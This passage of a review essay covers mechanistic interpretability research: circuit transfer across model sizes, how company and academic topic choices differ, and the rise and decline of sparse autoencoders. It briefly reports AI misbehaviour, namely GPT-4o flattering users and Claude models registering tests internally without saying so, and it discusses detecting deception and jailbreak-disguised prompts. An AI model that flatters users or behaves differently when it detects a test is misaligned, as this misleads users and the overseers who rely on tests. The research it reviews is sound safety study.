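Circuits seem to carry over less well. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used circuits from smaller models to predict circuits in larger ones, with partial success across six tasks and two model families. The predictions worked best from a 1-billion to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a far smaller jump than the one to a frontier model, and worked less well for larger size gaps and for Qwen 2.5.

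How hard a model is to study may depend more on its design than on its size. Language models contain attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. In the older design, which GPT-2 uses, each head has its own set of some intermediate values. In many newer models, groups of heads share these values, so the model needs fewer resources to run. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three kinds of circuit in six models and found that the design predicted a circuit's shape better than the number of weights did. In models with shared values, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and broke cleanly when the researchers disabled those heads, while circuits in the older design were spread out and harder to disrupt.

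*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) also found a difference between the designs, but seemingly in the opposite direction. Interfering with a single head changed as many as 43% to 63% of answers in models with the older design, but only 20% in models with the newer one. The two papers may measure different things. According to both, a result from the older design may fail in the newer one, and *Convergence Without Understanding* adds that most of the mechanistic literature is about the older design. A researcher who moves from GPT-2 to a Llama 3 model of any size changes the design as well as the scale.

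The same paper compared activations across models and found a similarity of 0.875, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the point where the models settled on an answer and 0.274 after it. From these scores, the paper predicts that findings about how models process their input, such as how they recall facts, should carry over to other models, while findings about reasoning in the later layers probably won't. It did not test this directly. Armstrong and colleagues applied their correctness tool three-quarters of the way through each model, and it still carried over well, so the boundary may be less sharp than the scores suggest.

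Extrapolating from small models to larger ones is easier when the developer designs the models to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) measured four interpretability properties in small models of this kind and used the results to predict the same properties in an 8-billion-parameter version. Three predictions were close, and the larger model did better than predicted on the fourth property. Today's frontier models weren't built this way, so the result doesn't apply to them.

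There are also reasons to expect more difficulty with models above 70 billion weights. *Not All Attention Is Equal* points out that larger models have many more combinations of components to check, and that each output may depend on more components. Larger models may also pack more concepts into overlapping activations, though this is still a hypothesis.

The largest model in any of these tests has 72 billion weights. Running the same tests on a frontier model would require its activations, so only the developer could test Claude or Gemini this way or allow others to. The developer could use a refusal direction that outsiders built on a small open model, and publish the recovery score without releasing any activations.

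## Does industry involvement change which questions are asked?

Researchers with the same model and the same tools can ask different questions. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen mortgage applications. A rejected applicant wants to know what counted against them. A regulator wants to know whether the model treats a name or a postcode as a sign of race, and whether it learned to do this from its training data. The company that built the model may care more about whether it deceives its testers, how to monitor it for deception, or how to edit that behaviour out.

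Activation patching could help researchers look for bias and deception. For bias, they could take two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, copy the activation at the name from one into the other, and see whether the decision changes. For deception, they could do the same with two prompts that differ only in whether they look like a test.

Nobody seems to have sorted interpretability papers by research question and compared those from companies with those from universities. The closest evidence comes from counts of safety research, which treat interpretability as a single topic, and from studies of AI research as a whole.

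### What companies publish on safety

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with certain keywords in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper in the one category that fit it best.

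| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Five smaller topics | 11 | 14% |

Work on human feedback unsurprisingly ranks first, because training models on people's judgements of their answers also makes chatbots more helpful. The 24% for interpretability is harder to interpret, because the study has no academic comparison group. Interpretability made up about 28% of the safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences. That category is broader, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that companies are unusually interested in the subject.

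The companies' real share may be lower than 24% because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, interpretability is fairly safe to publish, while some robustness work could help attackers and may stay secret.

Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised a different problem in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study. Conmy said the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability output, and listed three missing papers, two blog posts of a similar standard to an Anthropic post that the study had counted, and two more papers that would qualify under a looser definition. Delaney replied that the missing papers had no matching keyword in the title and no link on the company's website, and declined to add them because correcting the data for one company would make it inconsistent with the data for the others.

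Adding all seven items would raise interpretability's share to 30%, which would still rank second. The omission matters more when comparing the companies. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of the interpretability papers (they give the total as both 19 and 17), and suggest that the topic may reflect Anthropic's history more than company incentives in general. With seven more items from Google DeepMind, Anthropic's share would fall from around two-thirds to about half.

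### What a company gains from interpretability

Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research might benefit a company besides making its models safer. They expected interpretability to do little for a company's reputation with customers, who rarely see the results. Impressive papers do help with hiring, because technical people see them.

Regulation could give companies reasons both to pursue interpretability research and to avoid it. Several governments are considering rules that would require explanations for some automated decisions, and a company that understood its models well would find these rules easier to meet. But better tools could also make strict rules practical for the first time. For example, a government that wanted to stop driverless cars from using a pedestrian's demographic group in their decisions would need a way to check what information the cars use.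 Companies might worry that their own research would make such rules more likely.

The remaining benefit is usefulness, since people can more easily improve a system they understand. Delaney and colleagues thought this benefit was indirect but could be large.

None of these incentives clearly favours research on deception over research on bias. If anything, the regulatory incentive favours work on explanations and bias, because the proposed rules are about those topics. So if companies do concentrate on deception, something else probably explains it. Delaney and colleagues left out the values of employees and executives, partly because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of topic.

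Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives both kinds of reason in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Most of the essay is about danger. Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for models, which would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As a first step, one team at the company planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

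Amodei also says openly that Anthropic planned to sell interpretability as an advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions, and he told competitors who disliked this to invest more themselves. One of the essay's examples is mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. An AI company can therefore have a commercial reason to work on explanations for the people affected. But its customer is the lender, who needs an explanation that satisfies the law, and that explanation may not be the one that helps the applicant.

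Amodei opposed regulations that would require companies to run interpretability tests, and preferred ones that would make them disclose how they use interpretability. His stated reason is that the tests aren't good enough yet, though a company that feared burdensome rules would take the same position.

### Who studies bias and deployed systems

Strauss and colleagues found a clearer difference between companies and universities. Company work on safety and reliability was increasingly about alignment and testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias had become far more prominent at universities, and they even say that only academics now pay attention to it.

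This doesn't mean that companies neglect safety. They devoted 16% of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities. (The definition of alignment includes making systems functional and helpful, though, so some of this is hard to separate from product development.)

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk uses of AI. These papers made up 4% of company output and 6% of university output. Dividing their counts for particular areas by each group's total gives the following rates:

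| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Behaviour such as flattery and persuasion | 4 | 4 |

Companies studied accuracy at twice the academic rate, which makes sense because mistakes deter customers. They studied misinformation at about a third of the academic rate. The search was crude. For example, it counted a medical paper only if the paper mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it could have missed one that mentioned only "patients". This limitation affects both groups, so the contrast between them is more reliable than the totals.

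Academics also wrote little about these areas, and lack of data is a likely reason. Only the company that runs a chatbot has records of what millions of users asked it and how it answered. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) makes a similar point about technology in general: the companies that regulation would affect control the data that scientists need to study their products. Lack of data can explain why few academics study the effects of deployed chatbots, but it doesn't explain why companies leave bias to academics, since anyone can test an open-weight model for bias.

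### Does the split extend to interpretability?

If interpretability followed the same pattern, company researchers would study deception, monitoring and model editing, and academics would study bias, training data and explanations for affected people. Part of the field does divide this way. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two communities that both object to opaque AI. The safety community works on "interpretability", which means examining a model's mechanisms, while the ethics community works on "transparency", which means making decisions understandable to the people they affect.

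Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and labelled each by whether it used safety keywords, ethics keywords or both. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms and 2,959 used only ethics terms. Roytburg and Miller report that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. The separation may be less strict than this figure suggests, because about half of the authors with two or more papers had used both sets of terms.

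They didn't compare companies with universities, so the split could be between two intellectual traditions that each have members in both. Interpretability work at companies also covers topics on both sides of the split. In 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted components from one of the company's Claude models and reported that some responded to bias, a supposedly academic topic, and others to deception, power-seeking and unsafe code. Goodfire's Olmo project was about training data, another supposedly academic topic.

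Explanations for people affected by a model's decisions look like the clearest gap. The tools that companies have released are for researchers and developers, and an attribution graph would be little use to someone who has been denied a mortgage. But academic researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly don't write for affected people either.

### Evidence from the rest of AI

Studies of AI research in general can show whether companies choose different topics from academics, though most of their data predate today's language models.

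Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether company research covers a narrower range of topics. They started with 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used an algorithm to infer topics from words that tend to appear together. They then measured diversity in several ways. One of these, the Rao-Stirling index, adds up

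p<sub>i</sub> × p<sub>j</sub> × d<sub>ij</sub>

over every pair of different topics, where p is a topic's share of the research and d is the distance between the two topics. Topics that often appear in the same papers are close together.

If a lab splits its work evenly between sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and the distance between the two topics is 0.1, it scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The 2 is included because the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the lab replaced its transcoder work with research on explanations for mortgage applicants, at a distance of 0.9 from sparse autoencoders, its score would rise to 0.45, although it would still have two topics of equal size.

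Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 company papers and 1,000 other papers from after 2015. The company papers scored lower on all nine versions of the diversity measures. They were more often about advertising, recommendation systems and computing hardware, while academic papers were more often about health, law and ethics.

The difference was weaker when they compared individual organisations. Among 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers, companies' research tended to be narrower after accounting for how much each organisation published, but only two of the nine estimates were clearly different from zero. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Stanford, Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest. The four universities work with companies a lot, and the companies may have drawn them towards corporate topics. Alternatively, large, prestigious groups of any kind may pursue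 the same popular problems.

Klinger and colleagues also found that the diversity of AI research as a whole grew after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. They caution that some variety could be unhealthy, for example if academics stick with old methods out of inertia or because they lack equipment.

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and noted which qualities each sentence presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of papers and efficiency in 84%. Only 15% of papers linked the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. The share of papers with a company-affiliated author rose from 24% in the earlier years to 55% in the later ones.

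The headline figures pool both periods and all kinds of author, so they don't show whether company papers differed from academic ones or whether values changed as companies arrived. They therefore can't establish that companies introduced these values. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose famous papers, so the figures are also weak evidence about ordinary research.

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of ethical research at companies and universities. Of 519 companies that held AI patents and had published AI papers, 34.5% published anything on the ethical, social or legal side of AI between 2010 and 2022. The 100 leading companies devoted a smaller share of their AI research to it than the 100 leading universities did, and covered fewer topics. They wrote less often about moral and environmental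 concerns, for example. Three ways of classifying the papers gave similar results on the amount of research.

Averages over hundreds of firms hide large differences. IBM, Google and Microsoft published this kind of research at rates comparable to elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the main responsible-AI conferences had an industry author. Ten had authors from Google and nine had authors from Microsoft. If Strauss and colleagues are right that only academics now study bias, then some companies have pulled back from this research.

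The study's results also depend on how it defines responsible AI. Ahmed and colleagues trained their main classifier on papers from three conferences on ethics and society. A paper about detecting deception in a model's activations looks quite unlike those, so the classifier might not label it as responsible AI. The study could therefore partly be measuring which research community company researchers belong to.

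Funding might shape research topics even when researchers don't change employers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) argues that the technology industry's incentives can affect which questions researchers consider worth pursuing, but it measures citations rather than which questions researchers choose.

### Other reasons for the same choices

Companies seem to choose somewhat different topics from academics, at least in AI generally. They may also change what academics study, because their papers are widely cited and they hire students and supply tools. In the Klinger data, company papers got about twice as many citations as others, and still had a lead after accounting for topic. Inside a company, managers can intervene directly. Klinger and colleagues cite Google's opposition to the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models, which they say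 led to the dismissal of two of the company's leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

But academics might have chosen deception and monitoring anyway, because interpretability may have more to offer there. Somebody can test a model for bias from the outside by changing the names on a thousand applications. This works less well for deception, since a deceptive model might behave perfectly whenever it detected a test. Amodei compares it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. A scientist with no interest in Anthropic could find this argument persuasive. (Outside tests don't reveal where a bias comes from, so there is plenty for interpretability to do on that topic as well.)

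So far, this argument rests more on promise than on results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field against dismissive colleagues and lists cases in which studying a network's internals led to better models, starting with an image classifier in 2013. Potts is much less impressed by the field's record on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find the cause.

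Potts thinks interpretability could still help with safety in the long run, but advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". Potts also recommends deeper theory, richer studies of what people care about, and more concrete successes in improving models. Companies would gladly pay for work that improves models. Academics who took this advice would do work that looks more commercial, but their aim would be to win over sceptical colleagues. Potts gave the advice in an essay for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, so company sponsorship didn't prevent an academic from questioning the emphasis on safety.

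Fear of catastrophe could also have led companies and academics to the same topics. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motivation for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI when they began. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' priorities on both commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a focus on threats to human survival. They think this ideology spread from philosophy into companies and eventually into universities.

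This concern is hard to separate from the money behind it. Roytburg and Miller trace much of the safety agenda to effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority, and charities with similar views have paid for a good deal of mechanistic work. Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Strauss and colleagues have data on who received which grants. Philanthropy also supports the other side, as three foundations funded the research in which Strauss and colleagues call for more attention to harms from deployed systems.

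Selection also plays a part, since a student who already worries about deception may apply to Anthropic because the company studies it. Researchers can influence their employers too. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, linked the responsible-AI principles of more than 8,700 firms to job postings, publications and patents. They argue that competition for AI scientists, who tend to support such principles, pushes firms to adopt them. Adopting a principle takes little effort, so this is weaker evidence that scientists can change what a company studies.

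### A comparison that would help

Klinger and colleagues suggest checking whether researchers change topics when they move from a university to a company. To do this for interpretability, someone would have to label each researcher's papers and technical posts by the question they address, without seeing where the researcher worked at the time. They would then have to compare researchers who joined companies with similar researchers who turned down an offer.

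Suppose that deception accounted for 20% of both groups' work beforehand. Afterwards it accounts for 50% among those who joined companies and 40% among those who didn't. The estimated effect of the job is

(50 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 10 percentage points.

The other 20 points of change occurred in both groups. They might reflect scientific merit, charity funding or growing concern about catastrophe, but they might also reflect companies' influence on people who never worked for them, and career data alone can't separate these explanations.

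To help test the funding explanation, a charity could use its grant records to compare the later work of applicants it narrowly funded with that of applicants it narrowly rejected, much as Miserocchi and colleagues did with conference papers. Surveys could record what researchers think about catastrophic risk before they choose a topic. The best test of merit would be to study groups with no company ties, no money from these charities and no special interest in catastrophic risk. If they started studying deception about as quickly as everyone else after a strong result, the topic probably spread because it was a good one.

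## Did the field follow companies into sparse autoencoders, and out again?

Saphra and Wiegreffe gave the rush into sparse autoencoders after Anthropic's 2023 results as their example of the company's influence. Since then, several groups have found that simpler methods work as well or better, and Google DeepMind has cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic went back to studying individual neurons, which most of the field had abandoned for sparse autoencoders. Most of these steps have dates, so we can check who moved first.

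### How a sparse autoencoder works

A neuron in a language model is one of the thousands of intermediate values that a layer computes. Neurons would be convenient to study, but many seem to respond to several unrelated kinds of text. The leading explanation, called superposition, has been that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover the separate concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's summary of its first big paper on the method, describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 components.

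The autoencoder is a separate network that learns from a model's activations and leaves the model unchanged. It processes each activation, h, in two steps:

1. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix of learned numbers, adds an offset, and replaces any negative results with zero: z = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>h + b<sub>e</sub>). The list z has one number for each component, and most of those numbers should be zero.
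2. The decoder rebuilds h from z. Each component has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as h. The decoder multiplies each direction by that component's number in z, then adds everything up along with a second offset: ĥ = Dz + b, where the columns of D are the directions.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise the average of

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z<sub>1</sub>| + |z<sub>2</sub>| + … + |z<sub>m</sub>|).

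The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between h and its rebuilt version. The second term penalizes active components, with weight λ.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three components with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 1 and no offset, four possible values of z compare like this:

| z | Rebuilt activation | Error | Penalty | Loss |
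|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The second and third rows both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the third uses only one component and has a lower loss. The last row has the lowest loss even though its reconstruction is slightly wrong, because shrinking the remaining numbers also lowers the penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several ways around this shrinkage. Google DeepMind researchers developed two of them. OpenAI's version, TopK, keeps a fixed number of components for each activation.

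The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few components, which doesn't guarantee that a component means anything. Researchers have to work out the meaning afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate a component most strongly. If a component responded to the Colosseum and the Leaning Tower of Pisa but not the Eiffel Tower, they could reasonably guess that it represents "Italian landmarks" and then check that guess against further examples.

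### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

Superposition became a central idea in the field through company research. Olah, Cammarata and others at OpenAI described it in 2020, and an Anthropic team studied it in tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022). Sparse autoencoders have a more mixed history, since academics were already using related sparse methods on representations of language in 2018. In late 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the start-up Conjecture, posted on the AI Alignment Forum an early attempt to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders.

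Two fuller papers came out within weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) appeared in September. Sharkey was one of its authors, none of whom worked at a frontier company. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), whose authors were all at Anthropic, appeared on 4 October. Both groups found the components easier to interpret than the alternatives they tried. The gap was too short for either project to have started as a response to the other's paper, though the groups may have known of each other's plans.

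So outsiders didn't get the method from Anthropic's paper, but Anthropic did influence what they hoped to achieve with it. Cunningham and colleagues end with the goal of "enumerative safety", which they credit to the 2022 Anthropic paper. It means listing everything a model represents in order to guarantee that it won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people.

The two papers also offer a rough test of the effect of prestige, since they presented the same method at almost the same time and only one came from a famous company. If later researchers mostly read and cited Anthropic's, the company's name might be the reason. But Anthropic's paper also came with a website where anyone could browse the components, which probably attracted many readers who didn't care who had made it. The paper studied a model with a single layer, so readers who wanted results on more realistic models had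 a reason to prefer the other one.

The companies led more clearly in 2024, when the work moved to large models. Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet in May, and OpenAI applied them to GPT-4. Both models were closed, so nobody outside the companies could have done either project. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals, and said that Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired the format. Gemma Scope then gave outsiders ready-made autoencoders.

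Ideas also moved from universities to companies. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky (then at Yale), Chlenski (then at Columbia) and Nanda, presented an early version of the transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools later relied on transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode worked as one team to reproduce and extend that tracing work.

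### What the paper counts show

There appears to be no count of sparse autoencoder papers by year and employer, which would show whether work outside the companies took off after the 2023 papers or after the 2024 ones. The 2025 shallow review, a guide to AI safety research, lists 44 papers under sparse coding and 3 under causal abstraction on its interpretability page, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*. Research on causal abstraction matches each step of a procedure to a part of a network, then tests the match to see whether the network carries out that procedure.

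Sparse coding is the largest of the page's fourteen headings, with 22% of the 202 entries. Reverse engineering is second, with 33 entries.

This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders were popular among safety researchers in 2025. The 44-to-3 contrast is less reliable, because academics in language processing did much of the work on causal abstraction, and a guide to safety research may leave out papers not presented as safety work. The reviewers admit that their grouping isn't very "conceptually clean". A paper that uses sparse components to trace a circuit could go under either of the two biggest headings, and a paper that criticises sparse autoencoders presumably still counts as sparse coding. The list doesn't divide papers by employer or compare 2025 with earlier years, so it can't show that companies caused the popularity.

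### Simpler methods catch up

In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) tested ways of steering a model, which means changing its internals to push its output in a chosen direction. The model had to follow an instruction while including a given concept in its response. Simple methods did better than sparse autoencoders, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. The team was mostly at Stanford and included Potts.

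A month later, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse components help with classification. They trained probes to label texts, some using the sparse components of a model's activations and others using the ordinary activations. They made the task hard, for example by providing little data or wrong labels, because they expected sparse components to help most there. On average across the datasets, plain logistic regression on ordinary activations performed best under every condition.

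An earlier post from the same project had been more positive. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the team several times got promising results, but the advantage disappeared when they tried harder to find a good simple method. The team says they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes the negative result more believable.

Google DeepMind published its own negative results in March. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into complying). They ran the experiment on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model:

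1. They collected 4,046 training prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and added jailbreak text to some of the harmful ones. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous text contained.
2. They trained one set of probes on the model's ordinary activations and another on a few sparse components.
3. They tested both on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had never seen.

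They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that used a single component couldn't fit the training data well. Probes that used about 20 components could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. An ordinary probe that read the rebuilt activations instead of the originals scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts.

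Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. A component that responded to question marks was among the most useful for separating the two kinds of prompt, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the data before comparing the methods. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned the same shortcut and then failed on new prompts.

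Some results elsewhere were more positive. Smith and colleagues mention an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) at the Technical University of Denmark returned to the steering benchmark. They used labelled examples to choose the components, which brought sparse autoencoders close to the performance of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. The improvement is real, but sparse autoencoders were attractive partly because they could find concepts nobody had labelled.

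Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 test of getting a Llama model to answer in a chosen language. Averaging ordinary activations, much as in the refusal experiment described earlier, scored 84.5, while the same technique with sparse components scored 42.3. The two methods worked best at different layers, so the components may not account for the whole difference.

There are also doubts about whether the components are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known components, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The recovery rate depends a great deal on the setup. In another artificial test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the components when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody knows the true components of a real model, so researchers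 can't tell which of these cases it resembles.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Smith and colleagues announced in the same post that the team would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They thought the field had probably put too much into the method, though they still expected it to be useful for exploring strange behaviour. They wrote that their own results were "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and they also relied on the two earlier tests and a third, in which another group had tried to use sparse autoencoders to make a model forget things.

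In December 2025 the team described a broader change, from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They argued that researchers should start from a safety problem and find a measurable task that stands in for it. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and invent something more complicated only after those fail. Nanda had already become pessimistic about ambitious reverse engineering. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

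In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited work by a competitor, Anthropic, as one reason for the pivot. Simple steering had worked better than complex methods on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested.

Anthropic has since made a similar change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) replaces the sparse list z with ordinary English. One copy of a model writes a description of an activation, a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention one.

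On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from taking models apart to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons differ from Google DeepMind's. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Claude models have also misbehaved in ways that the company needs to investigate. The two companies reached similar positions about a year apart, Google DeepMind mainly because a method had worked less well than hoped and Anthropic mainly because the demand for safety work had grown.

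Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has abandoned sparse autoencoders. Months after making the research a lower priority, Google DeepMind released a much larger set for Gemma 3. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variety from the company's fellowship programme. Goodfire, which had earlier trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3 for *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, seems to have moved further away. The listing for *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview with two Goodfire researchers on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes a shift towards studying the geometry of activations.

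### Back to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his October 2026 essay about the neuron for cars and cats, Cammarata questioned the reason for building sparse autoencoders. If neurons aren't badly tangled, researchers don't need a second network to untangle them. Cammarata had worked on the evidence that persuaded the field they were badly tangled, and now thinks he and Olah misread it.

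Estimates of how many neurons are interpretable have risen sharply. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron in its small model 0 out of 14. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Better tools and newer models might explain much of the increase. The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against taking it too precisely.

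Goodfire followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the studied parts of a Qwen model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

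Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reached a similar view on 23 November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a small Llama model looks confusing from its inputs alone, because it is active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for one of the Gospels. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. *Part 2* reports that neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

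Outsiders have begun to challenge this work. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model and repeated the test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This result is compatible with the claim that each neuron has a clear job, but it means that a person explaining one output of a bigger model has many more neurons to explain. Hilton also objected, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

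Some researchers had never stopped studying neurons. Tigges and colleagues cite papers from 2021 onwards, including two by Mor Geva and others, and describe their work as a continuation of that research.

### Who moved first

| Step | Outside frontier companies | Inside frontier companies |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the idea of superposition | Related academic work by 2018 | OpenAI, 2020; Anthropic, September 2022 |
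| Applying sparse autoencoders | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022; Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 |
| Scaling to frontier models | None | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 |
| Testing against simple methods | *AxBench*, January 2025; Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | Smith and colleagues, March 2025 |
| Returning to neurons | Academic papers from 2021; Cammarata, October 2026 | Shone and Dunlap, November 2026 |

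Companies drew attention to the problem that sparse autoencoders were meant to solve, but outsiders developed the method at about the same time as Anthropic. Company influence looks strongest later, when the 2024 projects showed that the method worked on models whose internals outsiders couldn't access. Those results gave many people a good scientific reason to adopt the method, and only companies could have produced them.

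As the field moved away from sparse autoencoders, the three tests of early 2025 appeared so close together that the groups must have been working in parallel. They were probably responding to the same worry that two years of effort had produced few practical successes. The outside results then influenced Google DeepMind, by its own account.

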